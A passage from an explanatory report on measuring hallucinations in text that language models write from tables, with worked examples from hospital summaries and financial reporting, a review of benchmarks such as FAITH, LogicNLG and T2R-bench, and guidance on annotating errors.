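or about 98 summaries a day. Errors may cluster, since a confusing record can cause several at once. The same 100 errors would then fall in fewer summaries, so 4.9% is close to the worst case.

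The hospital also has to consider how serious the errors are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, object that a plain hallucination rate treats an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol as equal. Their study concerns answers to orthodontic questions, but the objection applies equally to summaries. Here are two hypothetical systems, each producing 20,000 statements a day:

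| | Statements wrong | Share of errors that are major | Errors a day | Major errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.5% | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| System B | 0.3% | 40% | 60 | 24 |

System B makes fewer mistakes but is more dangerous.

A simple way to grade errors is by the type of information they affect. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read images of prescriptions, puts invented medications in the top tier, invented clinical values in the second and invented administrative details in the third. This method is quick to apply, but a wrong patient identifier would belong in the top tier even though it is an administrative detail. Asgari and colleagues grade the possible harm on five levels, from minor to catastrophic, and combine this with how often the error occurs. Their scale requires more clinical judgement but can separate a wrong dose of a vitamin from a wrong dose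 of a blood thinner.

Their frequency scale is less suitable for a large hospital. It classes an error as very unlikely if it appears in fewer than 1% of notes, but an error in 0.9% of summaries would occur 18 times a day in this example. A limit on the number of major errors a day is safer. Separate limits for each level of severity are also better than one weighted score, in which a fall in trivial errors could hide a rise in dangerous ones.

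Clinicians will correct some errors before anyone acts on them. If p is the share of statements that are wrong, s the share of those errors that are major and c the share of major errors that reviewers catch, the number left each day is

20,000 × p × s × (1 − c)

If the error rate p is 0.5%, the share of errors that are major (s) is Asgari and colleagues' 44%, and reviewers catch 80% of major errors (c), 8.8 major errors a day would remain. The hospital would need to cut p to 0.057%, about a ninth of the original rate, to get down to one a day. If reviewers caught only half of the major errors, 22 a day would remain at the original rate. Because the result depends heavily on s and c, the hospital would have to measure both. The 44% comes from transcripts, and the 80% is only for illustration.

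Showing that a system meets such a limit takes a large sample. If one major error a day may remain after review, and reviewers catch 80% of them, then at most 0.025% of statements can contain a major error before review. To establish this with 95% confidence, a tester would need to check about 12,000 randomly chosen statements, or 1,200 summaries, and find no major errors. Finding no errors in the 135 insurance letters, even if the reviewers missed nothing, is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.2%, or 44 faulty letters in every 2,000.

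Omissions need a separate limit, because a score based only on the statements in a text does not count missing facts. Suppose one summary in ten covers a single abnormal result, which makes 200 abnormal results a day. A system that reported 45.7% of them, the best figure in Shukla and colleagues' test, would miss about 109 a day, more than the number of wrong statements in the original example.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

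The usual safeguard is for a clinician to read each text before anyone uses it. Clinicians can notice that a value is implausible or doesn't fit the patient, and they may know things that aren't in the data. For *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues asked staff at a London hospital to review summaries from an app in which patients log symptoms, medication, vital signs and journal entries. Some reviewers reported dosing errors. The researchers, who work for the app's maker, found that the model had never received the medication information the reviewers expected. A checker that compared the text only with the model's input would have missed this problem.

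Knowing the patient may help a nurse spot errors in a generated summary. In the BT-Nurse trials, outgoing nurses, who had just cared for the baby, disagreed that the summary was accurate in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.2% for incoming nurses. The overall pattern of answers did not differ significantly between the two groups, so this is only weak evidence that the person taking over a patient is not the best person to check the handover.

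None of these studies measured how many errors a clinician catches in ordinary work. Asgari and colleagues paid doctors to label every sentence, gave each note to two of them and had the software highlight the closest matching passages in the transcript. A doctor in a busy clinic has none of this help. In the survey described in *AgenticSum* (2026), raters saw two summaries of the same clinical note and picked the one with more hallucinated content, which is easier than finding an error in a single summary that may not contain one.

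The catch rate is likely to be lower in practice. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* warns that text from language models is fluent and often indistinguishable from an expert's. Shemtob and colleagues' raters could usually tell the two apart, but recognising a model's style doesn't reveal which of its statements are false. Time is a bigger obstacle, because a full check means reading the record, which took those doctors about 7 minutes and uses up most of the time the summary was meant to save. A quick read of the summary alone can catch an impossible value, but not a wrong value that looks plausible or a missing result.

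Links from each statement to its source make checking faster. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a pilot study in which doctors were given linked summaries to help them review heart-failure patients' charts. Those who relied on the summaries often finished sooner and were no less accurate. Automatic checkers such as VeriFact, which uses a language model to compare each statement with the patient's record, could also direct reviewers to doubtful statements. Links and flags on individual statements will not reveal omissions, however. For laboratory results and vital signs, an ordinary program can list every value outside its limits beside the text, a simple and reliable protection against the most dangerous omissions.

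A hospital can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by inserting known errors into a sample of summaries during a trial and counting how many are corrected. The errors should include plausible wrong values and omitted abnormal results, since impossible values are easier to spot and would inflate the result.

### What regulators require

Regulation depends mainly on what the software is for. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must let the clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation, and it must not analyse signals such as those from a heart monitor. A program that summarises a medication list for a doctor could qualify, but one like BT-45 probably could not. The exemption does not cover software that makes recommendations to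 patients.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation is stricter. If software provides information that clinicians use to decide on diagnosis or treatment, the manufacturer generally needs approval from an independent body before selling it, and the requirements rise with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The EU AI Act's additional duties for AI in such devices, including human oversight, do not apply yet. In England, the National Health Service's clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require both the manufacturer and the organisation that uses the software to keep a hazard log and appoint a clinician to oversee safety.

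None of these rules sets a maximum hallucination rate. Manufacturers have to decide what level of risk is acceptable and justify it with evidence. A summary that only restates a record may fall outside the device rules if its maker presents it as an administrative tool.

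## What errors cost when the data are financial

Companies, news agencies and investment firms publish many texts based on tables of numbers. Earnings stories report a company's quarterly results, and market reports describe the day's movements in share prices, bond yields and commodity prices. Managers comment on their company's accounts in its annual report, and investment firms send clients summaries of how their savings have performed. Investors use these texts to decide what to buy and sell, and lenders use them to judge whether a borrower can repay. Many readers aren't professionals. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes a couple in Battle Creek, Michigan, who follow Kellogg's results in the local newspaper because one of them used to work there and they own shares in the company.

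Programs wrote earnings stories well before language models could. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, adopted a rule-based program called Wordsmith in 2014. Editors set the rules for each story's angle and wording, including exactly how far profits had to be from forecasts for the gap to be called large or small. According to Nieman Reports, Wordsmith could send out up to 500 words within a minute of a company's announcement, whereas reporters had aimed for 130 words in 15 to 20 minutes. Most of these stories appeared without an editor reading them first.

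Investors act on automated earnings stories. Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016) describes research by Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu, which found that trading increased in the shares of companies the AP began to cover only after it automated. By late 2015 the AP was publishing more than 4,000 earnings stories a quarter, up from about 400, and 57% of the companies had received no AP coverage before. If the automated story is the only news report on a small company, an investor would have to check the company's own announcement to find a mistake.

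### Mistakes in a company's results

An invented company reports these results:

| $ millions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 412.0 | 437.9 |
| Operating income | 49.4 | 48.2 |

Revenue is what the company received for its products. Operating income is what remains after the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. Dividing operating income by revenue gives the operating margin. Most of what an investor wants to know takes a calculation:

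Revenue growth = (437.9 − 412.0) / 412.0 ≈ 6.3%

Change in operating income = (48.2 − 49.4) / 49.4 ≈ −2.4%

Margin in 2024 = 49.4 / 412.0 ≈ 12.0%

Margin in 2025 = 48.2 / 437.9 ≈ 11.0%

The company's revenue grew, but its profit fell. The sentence "Revenue grew 6.3%" is faithful to the data, but an investor who read only that would think the year had gone well.

Errors of scale are easy to make because a financial table gives its scale only once, in the heading. If linearising the table drops the heading, the model may report revenue of $437.9 million as "$437.9" or "$437.9 thousand". A person who knows the company would notice, but a program that collects figures from news stories might not. Tables that mix scales are riskier, such as those that give earnings per share in dollars and everything else in millions.

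Mistakes about which year a figure belongs to can be harder to see. Many companies put the latest year in the first column, and others put it last. A model that reversed the columns above would write that revenue fell 5.9%, operating income rose 2.5% and the margin widened from 11.0% to 12.0%. All of these statements are false, but they are consistent with one another, and both margins are correct figures attached to the wrong years. If the company's bank required it to keep its margin above 11.5%, the reversed text would hide that the company had broken this condition.

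A wrong sign has a similar effect on a single figure. Accountants often write a fall of 2.4% as (2.4)%, and a model that ignores the brackets will report a rise. Operating income would then appear to be $50.6 million instead of $48.2 million. An investor who values the company at ten times its operating income would overvalue it by $24 million.

Percent and percentage points are easy to confuse when describing the change in margin. The margin fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, which is a drop of 1.0 percentage point, or about 8% of its earlier level. "The margin fell 1%" literally means that it fell from 12.0% to 11.9%. Operating income actually fell, but at a margin of 11.9% it would have risen roughly 5% from the year before, to about $52.0 million.

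Analysts often avoid this ambiguity by using basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. The fall in the margin is 98 basis points when calculated from the table and 100 when calculated from the rounded margins, so a tester has to decide whether to accept both. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a framework for grading model-written text in investment banking, warns that one wrong basis point in a pitch can damage a bank's credibility. It scores numerical consistency separately from factual accuracy, so a miscalculated ratio and a wrong company name count as different failures.

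### The Netflix story of 2015

A program can calculate correctly and still mislead readers if the data lack context. Netflix published its second-quarter results on 15 July 2015, the day its shares began trading after a seven-for-one split. Such a split turns each share into seven, each worth about a seventh as much, so the owner neither gains nor loses. Business Insider's *Humans* gives the price as about $700 the day before and about $98 afterwards.

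The AP's automated story had the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts". As Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* recounts, it compared profits of 6 cents a share with a forecast of 32 cents. The 6 cents was for a new share and the 32 cents for an old one. Other outlets correctly reported that Netflix had beaten a forecast of 4 cents. The AP's story also gave a 71% fall in the share price since the start of the year. But anyone who had owned one share in January now owned seven, each worth 29% of the original price:

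7 × (1 − 0.71) = 2.03

The investment had roughly doubled.

Nieman Reports traces the error to the AP's figures, which came from analysts at Zacks Investment Research and did not reflect the split. Wordsmith's sentences were therefore false but faithful to their data, and a checker that compared them with the same data would have accepted them. A field recording the split would have let the program adjust the old prices and forecasts, and an alarm for extreme values, which Wordsmith lacked, would have sent the story to an editor. The alarm would also have held up some true stories about collapsing shares, but an editor should read those before publication too.

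The AP corrected its story, but other outlets had republished it, and uncorrected copies stayed online. The harm was probably small because so many journalists cover Netflix. Its shares rose more than 10% on the results, so the false report does not seem to have misled most investors. A small company with no other coverage might have fared worse.

Human reporters also get these facts wrong. Liedtke, an AP reporter who wrote about Netflix's results that day, had to withdraw a statement that the stock split had happened the week before (*Correction*). The AP says automation lowered its error rate for earnings stories, but it declined to give Nieman Reports the figures.

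### Recovering hidden numbers from annual reports

Programmers wrote the formulas that Wordsmith used, but a language model has to find the right cells and work out what to calculate. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this with the annual reports of large American companies in the S&P 500 index.

The researchers took sentences from the section where managers discuss the year's results and hid one number in each. For the invented company, the sentence might be "Revenue grew by [hidden] in 2025". The model received the section's tables, the sentence introducing each table, and the sentences just before and after the gap. It also got a hint about the type of answer, such as a percentage or an amount. It then wrote out its reasoning and filled the gap with a number and a unit.

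This works only if the gap has one correct answer, the original sentence agrees with the tables, and the model can work out the answer from its input. To check the last condition, financial experts examined 1,124 numbers from nine companies' reports. They judged only 300 recoverable from the tables and text supplied, so almost three-quarters of the numbers in this human-written commentary came from somewhere else. Using such commentary as reference texts would cause the same problem as WikiBio.

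The main test covered 453 companies and used three language models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of the experts. It kept only the 2,406 numbers that all three models labeled recoverable. When the researchers tried this method on the expert-checked numbers, the models unanimously labeled 287 recoverable, and the experts agreed on 276 of them.

A program scores an answer by converting it and the true figure to the same scale, then rounding both to the precision of the less precise one. "$1,230 million" therefore matches "USD 1.23 billion". The rule allows for different ways of writing a number but can be lenient. For example, an answer of "$400 million" would match a true figure of $437.9 million, because both round to 400.

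Zhang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of inference. A direct lookup copies one cell, such as revenue of 437.9. A comparative calculation, such as revenue growth, uses one measure at different times or in different categories. A bivariate calculation, such as operating margin, combines two measures, and a multivariate calculation needs at least three measures or a series of steps. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for nine of the 16 models they tested. The last four columns break down the expert-checked numbers.

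| Model | Main test (2,406) | Expert-checked (300) | Lookup (212) | Comparative (58) | Bivariate (22) | Multivariate (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 93.0 | 96.2 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.7 | 91.0 | 94.8 | 82.8 | 90.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.2 | 78.0 | 85.4 | 70.6 | 40.9 | 37.5 |
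| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 68.0 | 80.7 | 34.5 | 45.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 27.0 | 35.3 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 56.0 | 66.0 | 36.2 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 32.0 | 42.5 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly because the inference is complex. The expert-checked numbers support this, although eight multivariate items are too few to rank the models. The main test supports it less clearly, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B both did better on bivariate calculations (96.3% and 53.3% correct) than on lookups (91.8% and 34.7%).

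Errors of scale may explain this reversal. Models often found the right digits but wrote "$150" instead of "$150 million". Correcting only these errors would raise Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%. Lookups often involve amounts of money, whereas many bivariate calculations produce percentages, which don't need a word like "million". The choice of numbers may also have contributed, since a hard calculation stayed in the main test only if three models all rated it as possible.

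One multivariate item concerned Mohawk Commons, a shopping center in New York State. An investment fund had paid a hidden amount for 90% of a venture that bought the center for $62.1 million. The true amount was $20.2 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million, almost three times too much, because they ignored the mortgage. The table listed $7.2 million of mortgage debt as the share belonging to an 18.1% stake. Gemini 2.5 Pro used this to work out the whole debt and subtracted it from the price:

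7.2 / 0.181 ≈ 39.7

62.1 − 39.7 = 22.4

22.4 × 0.9 ≈ 20.2

The model was slightly lucky to be marked correct. The first division gives 39.78, and keeping the extra digits leads to $20.1 million, which the scoring rule would have marked wrong. A test should allow for rounding when the table contains rounded figures.

The three models that selected the numbers also took the test, which probably favored them. They had failed to agree on 24 of the 300 numbers that the experts considered recoverable, and similar numbers would be missing from the main test. But the experts considered about 4% of the numbers the models accepted unrecoverable. If the main test has the same proportion, Claude Sonnet 4's 95.6% is close to the highest score anyone could expect.

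Filling a gap is also easier in some respects than writing a commentary, because a person has already chosen the fact, the period and the surrounding words. "Operating income fell by [hidden]" reveals the direction of the change, so the test can't show whether the model would have written "rose". The test also doesn't cover invented causes or omissions. A model writing freely might make fewer numerical errors than these scores suggest, because it can leave out figures that are hard to calculate, or more, because it has to choose its own comparisons.

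A model may also supply the missing number from memory, since the annual reports are public and the original sentence could have been in its training data. Testers could check for this by changing the figures in the tables and recalculating the answers, as Wang and Liu did with football data.

### Market reports and investment memos

Tests of free writing have to deal with much more than numbers. In *DataTales*, Yang, Liu and Kan (2024) paired 4,900 financial market reports with the corresponding market data and found that language models lacked the precision and depth of analysis that such reports need. A good market report usually explains why prices moved, which a table of prices can't establish. An example in *KAHAN* (Yang, Deng and Kan) mentions analysts' predictions about the next rise in interest rates, but the data beside it contain only dates, prices, yields and trading volumes.

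The KAHAN system writes these reports in stages. A language model first lists questions about each share index or commodity and writes code to calculate the answers. It then compares pairs and groups, looks for patterns across the whole market, and writes the report from these findings. The researchers tested KAHAN on 460 sets of DataTales data. Another model split each report into single claims and checked them, mostly against figures a program had calculated from the tables.

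When GPT-4o wrote the reports, 1.8% of claims failed with KAHAN, compared with 0.3% with a simple prompt. But the KAHAN reports contained more causal explanations, an average of 4.9 each compared with 1.5. KAHAN also raised the failure rate for Qwen2.5 7B, from 2.3% to 5.9%, but lowered it for Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.3% to 2.2%.

Of GPT-4o's errors with KAHAN, 63% were errors of interpretation, such as a claim that an indicator showed strong upward momentum, 28% were miscalculations, and 9% were misreported raw data. A test that only compared copied figures with the table would miss most of these errors. The 98.2% figure may also be too high, because the checking model could use Wikipedia's finance articles as well. Those articles can confirm that rising interest rates tend to hurt technology shares, but they can't show that this happened on a particular day.

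Readers may value the riskier material. The researchers asked a trader and an analyst to rank the reports in each of 30 sets by how useful they were for investment decisions, without knowing which system wrote each one. The trader ranked KAHAN's report first in 80% of cases. The analyst, who preferred something shorter, ranked it first in 20%. Two people can't represent their professions, but the trader's choices show why a firm should measure accuracy separately from usefulness.

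Scores fall sharply when a model writes a long report straight from a large table. *T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 457 real tables from finance and other industries. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 53.5% for numerical accuracy overall, 74.6% on single tables and 28.4% on the largest tables. The score on the largest tables was low partly because the researchers cut off tables that were too long for the model to read. In one report, DeepSeek-R1 added up a column of prices incorrectly and took gross sales from the wrong table. A judge model still gave DeepSeek-R1's reports an average of 89.5 out of 100 for general quality. The automatic scoring was somewhat harsh, since it gave reports by human experts 89.3 overall, while human judges gave them 96.5.

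Newer systems make far fewer mistakes per statement, but their documents are long enough that many still contain at least one. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), Luo, Gong and colleagues had four recent AI agents write a memo on each of 30 companies for each of 12 quarters. They checked the 77,272 financial claims in the resulting 1,440 memos against official filings. Depending on the agent, the filings contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of claims, and 36.9% to 41.1% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

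The average memo had about 54 claims. If errors were independent, as in the hospital calculation, about 47% of memos would contain at least one error at the lowest error rate and 62% at the highest. The actual shares were lower, which suggests that errors cluster in some memos. An investor who reads five memos should still expect about two to contain a false claim. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the lowest share of faulty memos, but the gap between it and the worst agent was only 15 memos out of 360, which could be due to chance.

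Luo and colleagues sort the errors into four patterns: time, unit, context and concept. The first two resemble the period and scale errors in the invented company's results. Confusing operating income with net income, which is what remains after interest and tax, would be a concept error. These figures cover only contradictions, so a memo that contains no contradictions may still contain unsupported additions.

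Finding one false claim among 54 is slow work, because the evidence may be in a different part of the filing. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark for finding errors in financial documents, has a separate category for such cases. In its example, a report's text gives a growth figure for passenger numbers that seems plausible on its own but contradicts a table elsewhere in the document.

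### What securities regulators require

FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, holds them responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Its Rule 2210 bans false and misleading statements, and bans leaving out an important fact if the omission would mislead the reader. A firm that recommended the invented company's shares because revenue grew 6.3%, without mentioning the fall in profit, could therefore break the rule even though the sentence was faithful to the data.

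The guidance also allows a firm to link to further information, but the link can't correct a statement that is false on its face, so attaching the source table to a wrong summary would not excuse it. FINRA also generally forbids firms to predict investment returns in material for ordinary investors. If a model adds that a fund "should return 8% next year", the firm could break this rule even if the rest of the text matches the data.

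A firm's general commentary on the day's market needs no prior approval from a senior supervisor, provided it does not promote the firm's products. Once a firm has filed a mutual fund's fact sheet with FINRA, it does not have to file later versions that only update the statistics, describe market events or report changes in the fund's holdings. These exemptions cover much of the routine writing that firms might give to a model, so the firm's own checks are the main protection against errors.

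The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA (2024), expects firms that use AI to still meet their duties under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, including the duty to act in the client's best interest. Senior management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them (FX News Group, *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services*). The guidance also covers outside tools such as ChatGPT, even if staff use them without senior management's knowledge (Digital Watch, *EU watchdog sets AI guidelines for banks*).

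These rules apply to investment firms, not news agencies, so FINRA's rule would not have covered the AP's story about Netflix. Neither FINRA nor ESMA sets a maximum error rate. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its guidance for 2026, suggests that firms test models for accuracy, have people review the output, and keep records of prompts, outputs and model versions. A firm should also keep the table behind each text, because without it nobody can tell later whether a false figure came from the model or from the data feed.

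## Choosing test tables and marking errors by hand

The error rate in a test can depend more on the tables than on the model. For *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) had three small open models write texts from five kinds of data. Error rates differed little between the models but widely between the kinds of data. Weather forecasts averaged more than eight errors each, while descriptions of entries in Wikidata, an online database of facts, averaged about one. The type of error also varied. In the Wikidata texts, claims that the data could not confirm or refute outnumbered contradictions by about nine to one.

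A hospital that wants to know how a system will perform on its own records should test it on those records. Most published results instead come from benchmarks, which are public collections of tables that let researchers compare systems on the same data.

### What the main benchmarks test

| Benchmark | Source of the tables | Size | What the system writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | Wikipedia infoboxes | 728,000 examples | One sentence introducing a person |
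| ToTTo | Wikipedia | 136,000 examples | One sentence about selected cells |
| RotoWire | Basketball statistics | 4,900 examples | A game report of about 300 words |
| LogicNLG | Wikipedia | 37,000 examples | One sentence that needs inference |
| Logic2Text | Wikipedia | 10,753 examples | One sentence expressing a given calculation |
| SciTables | Computer science papers | 118,895 examples | A paragraph about research results |
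| T2R-bench | Public statistics and industry data | 910 questions on 457 tables | A report of roughly 950 words |

WikiBio needs almost no calculation, so it mainly tests whether a system adds facts that aren't in the infobox. ToTTo highlights the cells to describe, so the system doesn't have to choose what to report. Human annotators revised ToTTo's reference texts, so these should contain fewer extra facts than WikiBio's.

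RotoWire is harder because the system has to pick a few dozen facts from several tables and calculate some of them. The data give the points for each quarter, so the system has to add the first two to get the half-time score. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, explain that a player has a "double-double" after reaching ten or more in exactly two of five statistics, such as points and rebounds. A system that has only learned that the phrase often follows a good player's name will get it wrong.

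LogicNLG and Logic2Text both consist of logical statements. In LogicNLG the system receives a table and must decide what to infer from it. In Logic2Text it also receives a logical form, a small program that returns true when run on the table. *Logic2Text* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a table of OPEC members. The program finds the row with the latest joining date and checks that the country is Angola and the region is Africa. The system only has to put this into words, so a good score on Logic2Text doesn't show that it can find a true fact itself.

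The Logic2Text descriptions cover seven types of inference: counts, superlatives, comparisons, totals and averages, majorities, unique values and ranks. Testers can use this list to check that their own tables let a system attempt each type. The dataset's pairs of programs and sentences contain some errors. Two graduate students checked 200 pairs of each type and found at least 90% of each type correct.

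*SciTables* (Alizade, Kong and Maity, 2026) pairs tables from computer science papers with the paragraphs that discuss them. More than a third of the tables have headings on several levels, and almost half of the cells hold decimals or other values where precision matters. The paragraphs often explain results as well as report them. One says that a system answered questions about images better because captions supplied extra clues, but its table lists only accuracy scores. Alizade and colleagues treat the lack of such explanations in generated text as a weakness, although in a test of faithfulness it is a strength because the table can't support them.

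Their paper also contains the kind of mistake a tester should look for. It lists 400,000 examples for WikiBio and 11,000 for RotoWire, but these are the vocabulary sizes in the comparison that Chen and colleagues published with LogicNLG, so somebody probably read the wrong column.

T2R-bench is the closest of these benchmarks to business reporting. It includes 38 tables with more than 50,000 cells each. For each question, Zhang and colleagues list the points that a report should cover, between four and five on average, so omissions can be measured. To get these points, they had three language models write reports and GPT-4o extract the main content, which people then checked and refined. But a fact that all three models overlooked may be missing from the list.

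### How LogicNLG works

Chen and colleagues built LogicNLG from TabFact, a fact-checking collection of true and false statements that people wrote about Wikipedia tables. LogicNLG includes only the true statements from the part of TabFact where the writers had to use inference, which leaves 7,392 tables with about five statements each. Chen and colleagues split the statements into 28,450 for training, 4,260 for validation (which developers use to choose settings), and 4,305 for the final test.

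LogicNLG's tables mostly concern sports, politics and entertainment, and its statements average 11 words. Short statements keep the focus on inference, but they make the dataset weak evidence of how a system would handle a long report.

For one test, crowd workers made the validation and test statements false by changing as few words as possible, such as "more" to "less". The new word had to be about as common as the old one, so that word frequency alone wouldn't make the true version more probable. Chen and colleagues then checked which version each generator assigned a higher probability. The best generator assigned it to the true version 66.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

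A generator that can recognise a true sentence may still write false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore had computer science graduate students grade a sample of 200 generated sentences. These invented examples illustrate the four grades, using the medal table in which Canada has three gold medals and one silver, Mexico two and three, and Colombia one and three:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
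| Nonsense | Garbled or repetitive | "Canada won Canada the gold more gold." |
| Wrong | Fluent but false | "Canada won 2 more gold medals than Mexico." |
| Partly correct | Several facts, at least one of them true | "Canada won the most gold and the most silver medals." |
| Correct | Fluent and true | "Colombia won the fewest gold medals." |

Even for the best model, just over 20% of sentences were fully correct, far below its scores on the automatic metrics NLI-Acc and SP-Acc. The models did best with order in time and with words such as "both" and "neither". They did much worse with "only" and "unique", probably because a single overlooked row can make such a claim false.

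The 20% figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way if all 200 sentences came from the best model, and a wider one if the sentences were split among several models. These systems date from 2020, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

The four grades have drawbacks for anyone reusing them. A partly correct sentence contains a false claim, so a faithfulness test should count it as a failure. The grades also don't separate contradictions from unsupported additions, or show which words were wrong.

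### Tables the model may already know

LogicNLG has been public since 2020, and its tables were on Wikipedia before that. Companies train language models on text from much of the web, so a current model's training data may include a test table, the article around it and even the reference sentence. Researchers call this contamination. The model can then reproduce a true sentence from its training data instead of working it out from the table, and its score will overstate how well it describes new tables, such as those in a hospital's private records.

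Researchers can also contaminate a model by testing it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviews studies of closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. When researchers send benchmark data to the service, the company may use it to train the model further. A hospital that tests a closed model should therefore get the provider's agreement not to train on its tables, to protect both its test set and its patients' privacy.

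The best protection is to use data created after the model's training ended. Kasner and Dušek's program Quintd downloads current records from public services, including weather data and ice hockey results. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) collects recent Wikipedia tables on demand.

Newly downloaded data can still contain old facts. No model can have memorised last night's hockey score, but the specifications of an old phone may have been online for years. Kasner and Dušek also published the records they had collected by January 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. A tester should run the program again instead of reusing those records. If no new data are available, changing the values in old tables, as Wang and Liu did with football records, at least reveals when a model is relying on memory.

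Fresh data come without reference texts, but a test of faithfulness doesn't need them, because annotators compare the output with the data alone.

The tester should also save exactly what the model received. Kasner and Dušek noticed that models guessed when a unit was missing, for example whether a wind speed was in kilometres per hour or metres per second, so they added units. They also removed irrelevant fields such as file names and thinned out the longest records. These changes are sensible but make the task easier, so a hospital should make them in the test only if it will also make them in daily use.

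A random sample of recent tables gives the fairest estimate of a hospital's everyday error rate. It may miss rare but dangerous cases, so the tester should add a second set of deliberately difficult tables. These might include a result exactly at the limit, a missed test, a change of units, or a last value that reverses the trend. The tester should score the two sets separately, because a combined score would not show the error rate in ordinary use or on difficult cases.

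### Marking a passage

Annotators can split a text into separate statements and label each one, or they can highlight the words that are wrong. Splitting gives the total number of statements, which is needed to calculate the share that is false. Highlighting shows developers exactly where the system failed. Doing both takes little extra time. Either way, annotators need to see the whole text, because some statements mislead only in context.

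Thomson and Reiter have annotators place each error in one of six categories:

- a wrong number
- a wrong name, including places and days of the week
- any other wrong word
- a context error, which is literally true but leads the reader to a false conclusion
- a claim that is not checkable
- any other error

They also tried more technical categories, such as "incorrect referring expression", but some annotators struggled to understand them.

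Kasner and Dušek use only four error categories: incorrect, not checkable, misleading and other. To get clearer boundaries between categories and better agreement between annotators, they did not separate wrong names from wrong numbers. In their example, the data describe a Nokia phone that comes in black, blue and grey and has a display of 320 by 240 pixels. "Produced in Finland" is not checkable, "320x320" is incorrect, and "available in black color" is misleading because it suggests that the phone comes only in black.

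"Not checkable" needs a narrower definition when the test compares a text with one table. Thomson and Reiter's annotators check facts against the real world, and use this label for claims that nobody could check or that would take too long to check. Checking a claim against a single table should never take too long, so the label can just mean an unsupported addition.

Suppose a system writes this about the creatinine table, in which the four results were 88, 97, 131 and 118 and the limit was 110:

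"Creatinine was 88 µmol/L on 3 March. The highest result was 131, on 17 March. Creatinine was above the limit of 110 on three of the four dates. After the antibiotic was stopped, it returned to normal. The most recent rise was 34 µmol/L."

An annotator could mark it as follows:

| Statement | Words to highlight | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine was 88 on 3 March | None | Supported | Matches the first row |
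| The highest result was 131, on 17 March | None | Supported | No other result is as high |
| It was above the limit on three of the four dates | "three" | Incorrect number | Only 131 and 118 are above 110 |
| The antibiotic was stopped | "After the antibiotic was stopped" | Not checkable | The table has no information on drugs |
| It returned to normal | "returned to normal" | Incorrect word | The last result, 118, is above 110 |
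| The most recent rise was 34 | The whole sentence | Misleading | It did rise from 97 to 131, but then it fell by 13 |

Two of the six statements are contradictions and one is an unsupported addition, so half of the statements are hallucinated. Counting the misleading statement would raise this to two-thirds. A tester has to decide before the marking starts whether misleading statements count, or the decision may depend on which result looks better.

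The passage also leaves out the latest result, 118, which a doctor would want to know. Annotators can't highlight this omission, because there are no words to mark. The tester should write a list of essential facts for each table before seeing any output, and have annotators tick off the ones that appear in the text.

### Settling disputes

Two careful annotators can mark the same sentence differently. One might highlight all of "After the antibiotic was stopped, it returned to normal" as a single error, while another marks two. Thomson and Reiter's annotators disagreed in a similar way about a report that said a player "led the bench". He had started the game and played poorly, so both "led" and "bench" were wrong, and some annotators marked one error while others marked two. The instructions can prevent many of these disagreements by requiring a separate mark for each claim that could be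 true or false on its own.

Another difficulty is that an annotator can often correct a false sentence in several ways. Suppose a report says that Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds, but those were Solomon Hill's numbers, and Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound. Changing the name takes one correction, and changing the numbers takes two. Thomson and Reiter tell annotators to choose the version with the fewest corrections.

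This rule is hard to follow when a sentence contains many facts. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, describe a sentence about a non-existent player called Dwyane Dragic. Two annotators assumed it meant Goran Dragic and marked seven errors, while the third assumed it meant Lou Williams and marked nine. The number of errors marked therefore depends partly on what the annotator thinks the text is about. The share of sentences with at least one error is more stable, since all three annotators agreed that this sentence was wrong.

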